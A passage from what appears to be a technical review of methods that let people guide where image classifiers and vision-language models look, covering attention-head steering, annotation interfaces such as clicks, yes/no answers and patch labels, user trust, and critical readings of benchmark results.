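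Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, built CHM-Corr++, an interface in which a person chooses which image patches the classifier compares. In one example, the classifier used only patches on a bird's body and answered "summer tanager". When the user added the beak, the answer changed to "cardinal", which was correct. Because unselected patches drop out of the comparison, this is close to a test of whether the selected patches are sufficient for the new answer, but the search for the 50 candidates still used the whole photograph.

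Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions in the user study. The classifier had labeled half of the 600 photographs correctly. For each decision, the participant saw the classifier's answer and five similar training photographs, with the matching patches marked, then accepted or rejected the answer. In 840 of the decisions, participants could also change which patches were selected and see new answers before deciding, and did so about twice per photograph.

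Participants decided correctly 72.7 per cent of the time with the static explanation and 73.6 per cent with the editable one, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.75$). When the classifier was right, they accepted its answer in 85.2 per cent of cases with the static version and 86.8 with the editable one. When it was wrong, they rejected the answer in only 60.1 and 59.4 per cent of cases. The results with editable attention differ according to what the editing did:

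| Classifier's answer before and after editing | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Right, stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right, became wrong | 75.2% |
| Wrong, stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong, became a different wrong answer | 62.1% |
| Wrong, became right | 65.4% |

Participants always judged the classifier's original answer, so these percentages show how they reacted when editing changed it. They rejected a correct answer 9 per cent of the time when editing left it unchanged and 25 per cent of the time when editing changed it, a rise of 16 points. For wrong answers, a change raised the rejection rate by 10 to 13 points. A change therefore increased distrust of the original answer about as much when it was right as when it was wrong, which would explain why editing gave no overall benefit. The photographs whose answers changed may also have been harder to begin with. Even when editing led the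 classifier to the correct species, participants kept the wrong original answer in about a third of cases.

Users could not correct some errors because they choose patches only after the classifier has found its 50 candidates. If none of those candidates shows the right species, no selection can produce it. The classifier labelled one chipping sparrow as a Baird's sparrow, a clay-colored sparrow, a vesper sparrow and a savannah sparrow in turn. In another case, a user changed a correct label, "rufous hummingbird", to "Anna's hummingbird". Nguyen and colleagues add that most of the birds were large and centred, so the classifier was usually attending to them already. Users might have more to correct in cluttered scenes, but the study did not test this.

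### From a mask at prediction time to a network that needs none

A clinician in a hurry may mark one suspicious area and one artefact on a scan and say nothing about the rest. The method in Zhang, Pan and colleagues, in *Visual Attention Prompted Prediction and Learning* (2024), accepts such an incomplete mask. Each pixel is indispensable (1), precluded (0) or undecided. A program makes $N$ random copies of the mask, in which every undecided pixel becomes 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the image by each copy $M_i$, runs the classifier on the result and records its confidence $w_i$ in the label. It then combines the copies into a refined mask:

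$$A = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, M_i$$

The classifier makes its actual prediction from the image multiplied by $A$. An undecided pixel's value in $A$ is roughly the average confidence over the copies that reveal it, so the pixel becomes brighter if revealing it tends to help. An indispensable pixel appears in every copy, and its value is the average confidence divided by $p$. In the experiments, $p = 0.1$, which makes this value about ten times as high as a typical undecided pixel's. A precluded pixel always gets zero, so its content cannot affect the prediction. Multiplying by $A$ therefore guarantees that the classifier ignores a precluded region, but only makes an indispensable region more prominent, without guaranteeing that the classifier uses it. In the full version, a small network learns how much weight to give each level of confidence.

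The formula uses the confidence in the correct label, which the clinician doesn't know in practice, so a test that followed the formula literally would leak some information about that label into the mask.

To turn these requests into a lesson, Zhang, Pan and colleagues train a second network that sees only the image. Besides the ordinary loss for both networks, they minimise

$$\lambda_1 \,\|W_o - W_m\|^2 + \lambda_2\, \| S_o(x) - S_m(A \odot x)\|^2$$

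where $W_m$ and $W_o$ are the convolutional weights of the networks with and without the mask, and $S_m$ and $S_o$ are their activations before the last layer. If the mask removes an artefact and the first network therefore has no activation there, the second network pays a penalty for responding to the artefact in the unmasked image. It has to learn from the image alone what the mask told the first network.

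Training used 30 scans for pancreatic tumours and 100 images for each of three other tasks. Accuracy was higher than that of an ordinary ResNet-18 on all four tasks, rising from 85.1 to 92.3 per cent for the tumours, from 66.4 to 69.5 for lung nodules, from 68.4 to 73.4 for the gender of people in photographs, and from 93.4 to 96.4 for natural and urban scenes. The best of four methods that use masks only in training was 0.5 to 2.4 points less accurate.

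It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the mask supplied at prediction time and how much from training, because the paper reports one figure per task and no separate result for the network that gets no mask. Its discussion attributes the gains to using masks at prediction time. But when Zhang, Pan and colleagues dropped the penalty on activations, accuracy on lung nodules fell back to 66.4 per cent, the same as without any masks, which is surprising if the mask itself produced most of the gain. The masks came from existing annotations, which for the lung scans were outlines of lesions with noise added. Such an outline may reveal that there is a lesion to find, which a clinician's uncertain mark would do less reliably.

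### Adding a bias to attention scores

Vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, allow a different kind of intervention. Such a model represents an image as a series of tokens, each a list of numbers for a small area, and processes them along with the text. Each of its layers contains several attention heads. A head gives every token a score $s_i$, converts the scores into weights $a_i$, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values $v_i$:

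$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

To redirect a head, a program adds $\alpha$ to the scores of image tokens inside the marked region and subtracts $\beta$ from those outside it. This multiplies the ratio of attention inside the region to attention outside it by $e^{\alpha+\beta}$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 2$, the factor is about 1,100, so a region that had 1 per cent of a head's attention to the image ends up with 92 per cent.

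The choice of heads matters a great deal, as Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, showed with comic strips. They asked the model Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel of a six-panel strip and measured how much attention every head paid to every panel. If $A_{k,j}$ is a head's attention to panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, its gaze score is

$$\frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

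A high score means the head attends to whichever panel the question is about. Most of the 1,152 heads scored close to zero. The 100 highest-scoring heads, the gaze heads, were concentrated in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described a whole strip, their attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

Gandikota and Bau then asked about the main event of a strip without naming a panel, while forcing all the image attention of these 100 heads onto one panel. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. Over 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn, the answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. Redirecting 100 random heads from similar layers gave 14.6 per cent, and redirecting all the heads gave 0.9 per cent because the output became gibberish. The gap was smaller when the random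 heads came from the half with the lowest gaze scores, which reached 38.6 per cent.

The bias doesn't have to be practically infinite. A bias of 10 still gave 79.8 per cent, while a bias of 1 gave 33.2. Gandikota and Bau also switched the target every 50 tokens while the model was writing, and its descriptions largely followed. But the model kept numbering the panels in the usual order, so it might write "2" before a description of panel 4 and mislead a reader who relied on the numbers.

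The same heads worked on ordinary photographs. When Gandikota and Bau directed them at an object in a COCO photograph and asked what was in that part of the image, the answer named the object in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent when they used other heads. The rate was 80.3 per cent for large objects and 61.7 per cent for small ones, after they had excluded most of the small objects for covering too few tokens.

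Three other model families scored between 60 and 70 per cent on the comic strips, but two LLaVA models scored below 40 and Bunny-3B only 8.3. Gandikota and Bau suggest a possible cause: the developers of the models that failed had kept the image-processing part fixed while training the rest. Anyone who wants to redirect a model this way first has to check that it has suitable heads.

In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) measured whether redirecting attention helps a model answer questions, which is a different test from whether the model describes the chosen region. They found that heads in early and late layers tend to attend to the same few places whatever the question, while heads in the middle layers attend to different places depending on the question. In its middle layers, a model attended to the menu board when asked the price of an espresso and to the clock when asked the time. SAGE applies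 the bias above, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 2$, to all the heads in a chosen layer. The masks come from other vision models, not from people.

Many of the published gains are upper bounds, because Song and Yoo picked the best layer for each test after seeing the scores. In a fairer comparison, they chose layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B in advance, from attention patterns alone, and kept it for every test. They also tried random masks of the same size. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

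| Test | No steering | Mask from a vision model | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 44.0 | 54.6 | 43.1 |
| Objects and their relations (GQA) | 57.1 | 62.3 | 57.0 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| Subtle differences between paired images (MMVP) | 35.6 | 35.7 | 35.2 |

The content of the mask mattered, and the benefit was largest on two of the tests. The result for reading text makes sense because a sign or menu usually takes up a small part of the photograph. But directing attention to the right place made almost no difference on the paired images, where the decisive detail is also often small.

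LLaVA-1.5 is one of the models that Gandikota and Bau could barely redirect. The two results are compatible, because Song and Yoo steered the model towards regions likely to help with the question, while the comic strips required it to describe an arbitrary panel. (The strips also had to be squashed to fit LLaVA's square input.)

Steering can lower the score as well as raise it. On a version of the paired-image test where the unsteered score was 61.5 per cent, only adding 5 inside the region lowered it to 57.5, only subtracting 2 outside lowered it to 54.1, and doing both raised it to 63.0. The split of attention among the image tokens depends only on the sum $\alpha + \beta$, so raising the region and suppressing the rest differ in their effect on the text. Raising the region takes attention away from the question, while suppressing the rest gives the question more. Song and Yoo also keep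 the mask fixed for the whole answer, which suits a question about one region better than a description that has to cover several. They switch the steering off after each answer, so nothing carries over to the next image.

### Does moving attention amount to using the region?

A large enough bias gives the region a larger share of the attention weights by construction. This is different from increasing the region's attribution, one of the six readings of "attend to this region", because an attention weight measures only how much of a token enters one head's output. When Selvaraju and colleagues corrected such weights, the answers did not improve. The results for the gaze heads show that some heads do control the answer, but a large share in the wrong heads has little effect, as the random heads show.

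Increasing attention to a region can also move the score in the wrong direction. Suppose the region contributes −1 to the score for "horse" and the rest of the image contributes +2, each multiplied by its attention weight. Raising the region's share of attention from 10 to 90 per cent lowers the score from 1.7 to −0.7. The model used the region as the person asked, but as evidence against the label they had in mind. The bias doesn't specify which label the region should support.

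The comic strips are good evidence that the model uses the marked panel, in the everyday sense of "use". The panels showed different scenes, so an answer that describes the scene in panel 4 must draw on panel 4. This doesn't show that the panel is sufficient, because the other 1,052 heads could still attend to the whole strip. It also doesn't show that the panel is necessary in the sense that applies to a classifier's score for the right label. A direct check would be to cover the marked region while keeping the heads pointed at it. If the answer stayed the same, its content would have come from somewhere else.

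All these interventions also depend on what the model has already learned. If redirecting attention produces an answer that the person can confirm is right, the model could already extract the evidence but had given it too little weight. If the answer stays wrong, the mark may be in the wrong place, the intervention may have reached the wrong attention heads, or the model may never have learned to recognise what the region contains. In the last case, redirection will not help, and the model needs further training.

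## How people point out a region the classifier missed

A person can reject the source tag on a horse photograph just by recognising that the bright area of the map is a tag. Asking the classifier to attend to the horse takes more steps, because the person must notice that the bright area leaves something out, decide what it is and mark it without help from the map. If five of the 49 cells in a seven-by-seven map are bright, the person has only those five to choose from when rejecting a region, but a neglected region could be anywhere in the other 44.

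*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five engineers, who had trouble even inspecting a network's attention. One wanted to check the attention map of every image but usually checked only some of the misclassified ones. Another said that judging a network's attention from examples felt like cherry picking. A third had often seen that a map was unreasonable but could do nothing about it, and wished for a drawing tool that would guide the network to features it had missed.

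Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse, a tool that partly automates the inspection of the maps. An object detector lists the types of object that appear in the bright areas of the maps, most frequent first. The user marks which types are relevant, and the tool then suggests which maps are reasonable. This works well for finding objects that a network should not use, such as neckties and bicycles. But a type of object that the network neglects in every image would never appear in the list, so the user has to think of it unaided.

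Another way to save effort is to choose which images people see. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention*, fitted a statistical model to a network's attribution maps and showed people the images with the most typical maps. Users worked faster because they saw similar errors repeatedly. But the model gives unusual maps low scores, so if the network neglects a region in only a few images, people may never see those images.

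### What each gesture can express

In He and colleagues' interface, users right-click to reject a region and left-click to ask the network to attend to one. The software divides the map into segments, so one right click selects a whole segment. Users should left-click the centre of the region the network ought to use, but the software records only that point, which doesn't show whether they mean the whole horse or only its head.

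Training then moves the map's centre of mass towards the centre of the clicked points. If a person clicks on two horses at opposite ends of a field, that centre lies on the grass between them, and a map concentrated on the grass would satisfy the loss. He et al. show examples in which the corrected map covers several objects, but the loss doesn't require this. The person can also right-click the grass if they think to do so.

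An even simpler method is to have people answer yes or no. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, collected such answers from 5,893 online workers for a method called CRAYON. For photographs of birds, the question was "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Workers saw the original photograph, a version in which the highlighted area stood out, and a version with that area in red. A pilot study had shown that the red could hide the picture underneath.

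For a network that detects smiles, workers answered the question "Can you determine if the person in the image is smiling?" They saw only the version of the image in which the highlighted area stood out. They were in effect judging whether that area is enough for a person to recognize a smile, which doesn't guarantee that it is enough for the network.

A worker who answers "no" doesn't indicate where the network should look instead. The worker may know perfectly well, but the interface has no place for it. A "yes" does identify a region, though only one that the network already uses. The training terms make both limits visible. With $M_p$ for the attribution of pixel $p$ on the map the worker judged and $M'_p$ for its attribution during retraining, both between 0 and 1, they are

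$$\text{yes:}\quad \sum_p M'_p\,(1-M_p) \qquad\qquad \text{no:}\quad \sum_p M'_p\,M_p$$

When a person answers "no" to an attribution map, training penalizes attribution where the map was bright but does not penalize it where the map was black. A network that relied on the lake can therefore shift to the bird, but it can equally well shift to the trees.

After a "yes", the penalty on attribution is high where the old map was dark. Suppose the old map gave 1 to a bird's beak, 0.1 to its wings and 0 to the lake. The worker who approves it probably means that the bird is the right thing to look at. But the penalty for a unit of attribution on the wings is 0.9, almost as high as on the lake. Approving a map therefore discourages the network from using the parts of the bird it had neglected.

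Lee and colleagues trained networks with each kind of answer alone. The table shows percentage accuracy on the group of images each network classified least accurately. In the bird dataset, the background predicts the type of bird in most training images, and in the face dataset, hair colour predicts smiling.

| Answers used in training | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 37.8 |
| Only "no" | 46.6 | 67.3 |
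| Only "yes" | 67.4 | 77.5 |
| Both | 72.3 | 83.3 |

The "yes" answers helped much more than the "no" answers, which suggests that showing a network good examples of where to look helps it more than telling it one place to avoid. The comparison isn't quite even, because the "yes" term had 50 times the weight of the "no" term on both datasets. Answers on 500 of the 4,795 bird photographs were enough to reach 69.7 per cent.

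A "yes" to one network's map can point out a region that another network missed. If the first network attends to the bird and the second doesn't, the approved map can be used to direct the second to the bird. Lee and colleagues reused workers' answers in this way to correct networks of a different design, ConvNeXt, whose own maps no worker had judged. Accuracy on the worst-classified group of birds rose from 66.2 to 76.7 per cent.

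Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier method, GRADIA, that asks the yes-or-no question and then has people draw a map wherever the network's map was irrelevant or its prediction wrong. The drawing shows which region the network should have used, which a "no" alone does not. GRADIA also collects these drawings for wrong predictions, where Teso and Kersting collected only a corrected label. However, the drawing brings back most of the work that the yes-or-no question was supposed to save.

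*Extracting Human Attention through Crowdsourced Patch Labeling* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which workers see six small patches cut from photographs and click the ones that contain at least part of the target object, such as a horse. The workers never see an attribution map, so they don't have to notice what the classifier neglected. Software combines their answers into a mask, repeats the process with smaller patches, and produces a graded picture of where the object is. A developer can compare this picture with the classifier's attribution map to find regions that are important to people but dark on the map.

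Chang and colleagues hide the rest of the photograph so that the surroundings can't influence the answer. This also rules out evidence that depends on the surroundings, such as the matching corners in the coloured images of Ross and colleagues. The question is only whether the patch contains a horse, so patches of flank and face count the same, whether or not a classifier should use them.

Drawing is the most flexible of these gestures. In DeepFuse, the user sees the network's current attention beside a suggested boundary, and can accept the suggestion or draw another. The result is still a mask of ones and zeros, which doesn't record why the region matters. One of the 12 people who tested the tool doubted that a binary mask was enough and wanted to give some areas more weight than others.

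### What an answer costs

A study by He and colleagues compared clicks with polygons. Sixteen students, all with some experience of machine learning, marked photographs of aeroplanes and boats for 45 minutes in each of four conditions. The researchers then retrained the network on these marks. Its accuracy before retraining was 81.1 per cent.

| Gesture | Images shown | Seconds per image | Accuracy afterwards |
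|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | Random | 8.7 | 82.0% |
| Click | Random | 6.7 | 82.2% |
| Polygon | Typical maps | 7.3 | 83.1% |
| Click | Typical maps | 5.3 | 84.3% |

Clicks saved about two seconds per image either way. With random images, clicking and drawing polygons led to almost the same accuracy, and the choice of images mattered at least as much as the gesture. The polygon tool lacked the right click, so people who drew polygons could only mark what the network should use. Part of any advantage for clicks may therefore come from being able to mark what it should not use.

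Twelve of the 16 students preferred clicking to drawing polygons. One of them said drawing polygons didn't feel like using their knowledge, since it only meant tracing the edge of an object. Some of the four who preferred polygons valued the exact contour, and others found clicking too boring to keep concentrating on.

Chang and colleagues measured much longer times for drawing a polygon. Their online workers took 37 to 48 seconds, depending on the dataset, compared with 7 to 9 seconds for the students. The workers had to place at least five points, and their pictures included lips and moustaches, which are harder to trace than an aeroplane. Comparing times across studies therefore gives little evidence of which gesture is fastest, and comparisons within each study are more informative.

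Chang and colleagues found that patch labels were up to 3.4 times faster than polygons, and the time varied less. They also calculate a theoretical speed-up of 21 to 30 times, but this assumes that a different worker labels each patch simultaneously. That would shorten the wait for a finished mask without reducing the amount of paid labour.

Polygon masks and patch labels improved accuracy by about the same amount. Chang and colleagues trained networks on 60 photographs from COCO, or 100 from each of two other collections, and compared training without masks, with polygons and with patch labels. Accuracy at telling boats from horses was 68.0 per cent without masks, 75.7 per cent with polygons and 76.2 per cent with patch labels. Accuracy at telling lipstick from moustaches was 57.0, 61.6 and 61.3 per cent respectively. On the third task, telling horses from humpback whales, the network was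 already 95 per cent accurate without masks, and either kind of mask added less than a percentage point.

The engineers who tested DeepFuse spent 25 minutes on average reviewing and correcting maps for a set of 500 photographs, or about three seconds per photograph. They could work this fast because the software sorted the maps and proposed boundaries, and because they could approve or change whole groups at once.

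The engineers had to repair a network that classifies people as male or female. Sun and colleagues had added a green star to a third of the men's photographs in the training data, and to all of the women's photographs in the test set and the set that the engineers reviewed. The network labelled 47.6 per cent of the test images correctly. Retraining without marks raised this to 79.0 per cent, and retraining with the engineers' marks raised it to 83.0 per cent on average, so the marks added four of the 35 points gained. Accuracy can't show whether the network learned to ignore the star, because the star identified women in both the reviewed images and the test images.

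### When people disagree

Two workers can disagree because a picture is unclear. Lee and colleagues showed each map to two workers and left it out of the correction if their answers differed. This removes only some of the doubtful cases. If a map is so ambiguous that each worker is equally likely to say yes or no, the two still agree half the time, and their answer is then used in training as if it were certain.

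Chang and colleagues keep the disagreement and measure it. With $a_i = 1$ for each "yes" and $-1$ for each "no" among $n$ workers, the consensus score of a patch is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\Big|$$

Four "yes" answers and one "no" give 0.6, while an even split gives 0. Low-scoring patches were blurred or contained only a small part of the object. High-scoring patches showed the whole object or a distinctive part of it, such as a horse's pointed ears.

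The mask then gives disputed patches an intermediate value. Chang and colleagues' loss trains the attribution map to match the mask, so the network learns to give these patches intermediate importance. But when half the workers say "horse", people are unsure what the patch shows. If it does show a horse's ear, it may be excellent evidence, and the split vote is no reason for a classifier to use it only half as much.

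More workers and better pictures will usually settle questions about what a picture contains. Six of the 12 engineers in the DeepFuse study raised a different difficulty. They said that correcting attention was subjective, because people may apply different criteria for where the network should look. One engineer pointed out that someone exploring a new model may not have any criteria yet. All 12 were looking at photographs of people, and it isn't obvious whether a network that classifies gender should use the face, the body or the clothes.

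Sun and colleagues suggest stricter guidelines for the people who mark images. These would make the masks more consistent and perhaps easier to learn from. Donahue and Grauman suspected the same of marks that reflect one person's taste. But the masks would reflect only the view of whoever wrote the guidelines, and that person could be wrong about which part of a leaf shows an early infection.

To check quality, Chang and colleagues mixed in patches with known answers and rejected workers who got fewer than nine out of ten right, which removed about a tenth of the submissions. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but if the question were which region *should* matter, it would also remove anyone who thoughtfully disagreed with the researchers. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give ambiguous masks for abstract labels, such as emotions or artistic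 styles.

### Masks made by other models

Software already makes many of the marks in these systems. DeepFuse's suggested boundaries come from Mask R-CNN, an object detector trained on 80 types of everyday object. It can outline a person or a bicycle, but it has no category for a lesion or a diseased patch of leaf. When an engineer approves a suggested outline without changes, the detector has chosen the region.

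Chang and colleagues started with a model that finds the most conspicuous part of a picture. In photographs of faces, it selected the whole face, whether the label was "wearing lipstick" or "moustache". The workers' patch labels then narrowed the mask to the lips or the moustache. Chang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose segmentation models, Segment Anything and SEEM, which outlined animals well against typical backgrounds but tended to merge facial features and sometimes missed marine animals.

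The face example is the more instructive failure because the outline was accurate. The whole face does stand out in the photograph, but most of it doesn't show whether the person is wearing lipstick. Only women wore lipstick in the photographs and only men had moustaches, so a mask of the whole face would have let the network use any other sign of gender.

*Learning to Look* (2025) goes further by replacing human marks with maps generated by a vision-language model. Such a map can reflect a person's intent if that person writes a description of what matters and the model locates it in the image. Asking for "the lips", for example, might produce a different mask from asking for "the face". If the description is only the class name, the region depends on what the model associates with that name, which could include the lake behind a water bird.

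ALIGN (2026) learns its masks jointly with the classifier. Intent is harder to establish here, because a mask learned only from images and labels is not based on any information about what a person would consider a good reason. On the horse photographs, a mask that simply keeps the most predictive region could select the source tag. A designer can build in preferences, such as for larger or more compact regions, but these would apply equally to horses and leaves. Better accuracy in new conditions would be a good reason to use such a mask, but the mask would still not be a record of what anyone asked for.

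People can still check masks that they didn't draw. Lee and colleagues' yes-or-no question would work as well for a machine-made mask as for a classifier's own map. It would also lose its main limitation, because the software could propose a region the classifier neglects for the person to approve. The person would still have to be willing to reject a mask that neatly outlines the wrong thing.

### How giving feedback affects the person

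Asking people to correct a system may change what they think of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested this in three experiments with simulated updates. The systems never learned from the feedback and their accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, so any change in people's opinions had to come from the experience of using them.

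In the first experiment, 107 online workers reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. The system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. Some participants only said whether the result was correct, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Drawing a missing box is similar to pointing out a neglected region, although the box is part of the system's answer, not an explanation of it. Honeycutt and colleagues also told half the participants that the system would update between rounds.

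According to the abstract, giving feedback on this task lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the experiment's results are weaker. Participants who corrected boxes didn't differ significantly from the others in trust, and the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance. They did perceive a greater decline in the system than the others did. An earlier study by the same group had found lower trust, and the new experiment reused that study's data for two of its four conditions. Telling participants that the system was updating made no significant difference to any of these measures.

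The other two experiments used a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to each classification. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the label and rated the words, and a third could also replace the words with better ones. Choosing a word the program had left out is like asking an image classifier to attend to a region it missed. Feedback showed no effect on participants' trust, their estimates of the program's accuracy or how relevant they found the words, either among the 144 online workers in one experiment or the 94 students in the other.

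Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective the task is. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting boxes means dwelling on obvious mistakes, which makes them easier to remember. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program their own way of thinking. If this explanation is right, a person who has to point out the horse to a classifier may lose some confidence in it, while a plant physiologist who marks a faint discoloration on a leaf may not.

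The experiments differed in more than subjectivity. Some used pictures and others used text, and only the text program gave reasons for its answers. People's estimates of accuracy fell over the three rounds for faces and rose for text. This happened whatever kind of feedback people gave, and in the text experiments even when they gave none, so feedback can't be the main cause.

Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a correction worked. People in the CHM-Corr++ study saw a new answer after each edit, but the system in the experiment with faces used none of its users' feedback. Even so, users who had been told that it was updating rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.7 out of 7 on average.

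## Whether requests to attend improve classifiers

Measurements are a better guide than users' impressions, and researchers have mostly used them to test three claims. The first is that requests to attend help less than rejections, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The second, that gains come from the regions people choose, is true of only some training methods. The third, that a classifier with a corrected map does better on new kinds of image, often fails on real images.

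### Requests compared with rejections

Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, made the most direct comparison. They used two versions of Fashion-MNIST with a small square in one corner of each picture. In one version the corner is random, and in the other, which they made themselves, it is the same for every picture of a class. On each version they trained one network without feedback, one with masks of the clothing (missing-region feedback) and one with masks of the squares (rejection).

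They scored each Grad-CAM map by its overlap with a mask, using the Dice score. If $A$ is the set of bright pixels and $B$ the set of marked ones, the score is

$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

| Corner | Feedback | Overlap with clothing | Overlap with square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.05 | 87.65% |
| Random | Request to attend | 0.44 | 0.03 | 85.20% |
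| Random | Rejection | 0.65 | 0.02 | 85.53% |
| Set by class | None | 0.21 | 0.04 | 88.00% |
| Set by class | Request to attend | 0.44 | 0.03 | 84.50% |
| Set by class | Rejection | 0.70 | 0.04 | 86.21% |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that rejection is more valuable than requests to attend and recommend collecting it instead. Rejection did move the maps further onto the clothing, but both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy, and the difference in accuracy between them is small. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of such a comparison is about half a percentage point, so the gap of 0.33 points on the random version is within sampling error. The gap of 1.71 points on the other version is too large to be sampling error, but it could still reflect ordinary variation between training runs, because they trained only one network per condition.

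The networks of Hagos and colleagues also seem to have had little accuracy to recover, since they reached about 88 per cent without correction. On a decoy version of the same clothing pictures, Friedrich and colleagues found that an uncorrected network reached only 58.3 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for a network trained and tested without squares. Either the uncorrected networks of Hagos and colleagues hardly used the squares, or the squares in the test images didn't reduce their accuracy.

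A more serious problem concerns what the request to attend told the network. The only explanation loss that Hagos and colleagues print is

$$\sum_n \big(M_n \cdot \mathrm{norm}(\text{Grad-CAM}(x_n))\big)^2$$

where $M_n$ is the mask for image $x_n$. If $M_n$ marks the square, this is an ordinary rejection penalty. If it marks the clothing, the same formula penalises attribution on the clothing, and a map that is black there has no loss at all. Since the overlap with the clothing rose, training probably used something else. They may have inverted the mask, which would make the "request" a rejection of everything except the clothing, or rewarded a match between map and mask. The paper leaves this unclear, so its results can't establish how much a request to attend is worth.

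The images also favour rejection. Each shows one item of clothing on a black background, so a network that stops using the square has only the clothing left to use.

The benchmark of Friedrich and colleagues is more careful. They ran each method five times and tested on images in which the shade of the square no longer predicts the class. These are some of their average accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST |
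|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 |
| Rejection through input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Rejection through Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| Request to attend through Grad-CAM (HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 |

All three corrections worked on digits. On clothing, HINT did not help, while the best rejection method removed the damage completely. About a third of that difference comes from the type of map, because rejection did much worse with Grad-CAM than with input gradients. Rejection with Grad-CAM still beat HINT, which also uses Grad-CAM, by 20 points.

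Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region was not enough to overcome the shortcut. But they didn't test HINT in its original form, which compares how people and the network rank regions. Their version minimises the squared difference between the attribution map and a mask with ones on the clothing and zeros elsewhere. This loss penalises attribution on the square, but the square covers only 16 of the 784 pixels. The loss can therefore stay low even when the square is bright, if the rest of the map matches the mask.

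Another of their results is hard to explain if requests to attend simply fail. HINT raised accuracy by 21 points when the mask covered only the top half of the clothing, but accuracy fell by 0.1 with the complete mask. Friedrich and colleagues say that incomplete and complete masks work about equally well, but they did not here. One possible explanation is that clothing often fills the picture, so a complete mask may include part of the square and reward the network for using it. Half a mask would include it less often. If so, the benchmark shows the danger of a shortcut inside the marked region more than a weakness of requests in general.

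On photographs of skin lesions, none of the six methods improved accuracy. The uncorrected network reached 88.4 per cent, and the network trained with HINT reached 87.7. Yet in the example Friedrich and colleagues show, HINT directed the map to the lesion more reliably than rejection did. The map of the network trained with rejection highlighted the dark corners of the image, another possible shortcut.

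Both comparisons put a shortcut into the training images and give the rejection method its exact location. Friedrich and colleagues then test whether the network still depends on the shortcut. A rejection provides all the information needed to solve that problem, whereas a request to attend to the clothing still lets the network use the square as well. Neither comparison includes a network that has no shortcut but overlooks a useful region, which is when a person would most need to make a request. The order can also be reversed, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs, where approving good maps helped much more than rejecting bad ones.

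The evidence therefore supports rejection when a person knows the shortcut and can mark it separately from the object, but it doesn't support collecting only rejections. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining feedback on right and wrong reasons, with more weight on whichever the person is surer about.

### Whether the choice of region matters

Friedrich and colleagues also gave each method an arbitrary mask, a small rectangle at the top or bottom of the picture that touched neither the digit nor the square. Such a mask should make no difference, but CDEP, one of the methods that penalise attribution, gained 17.8 points on Decoy MNIST with arbitrary masks, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct ones. A developer who tried only correct masks would have credited them with the whole gain.

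The same problem undermines the best-known result for requests to attend. HINT had raised accuracy on VQA-CP, a set of questions about pictures in which the common answers differ between training and test. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan repeated the training with substitutes for the human importance scores in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). One substitute reversed the scores, so that a region people had scored at 0.8 received 0.2. The others were random, either fixed from the start or redrawn on every pass through the training data.

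They did the same with Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), a related method that penalises a network if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs. "Standard" is VQAv2, in which the common answers are the same in training and test.

| Importance scores | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, standard | SCR, standard |
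|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, a network trained to rely more on the regions people ignored did as well as one trained to rely more on the regions people attended to. None of the differences between these versions was statistically significant. The versions trained on human scores and those trained on substitutes for the scores were both right or both wrong on about 90 per cent of the questions.

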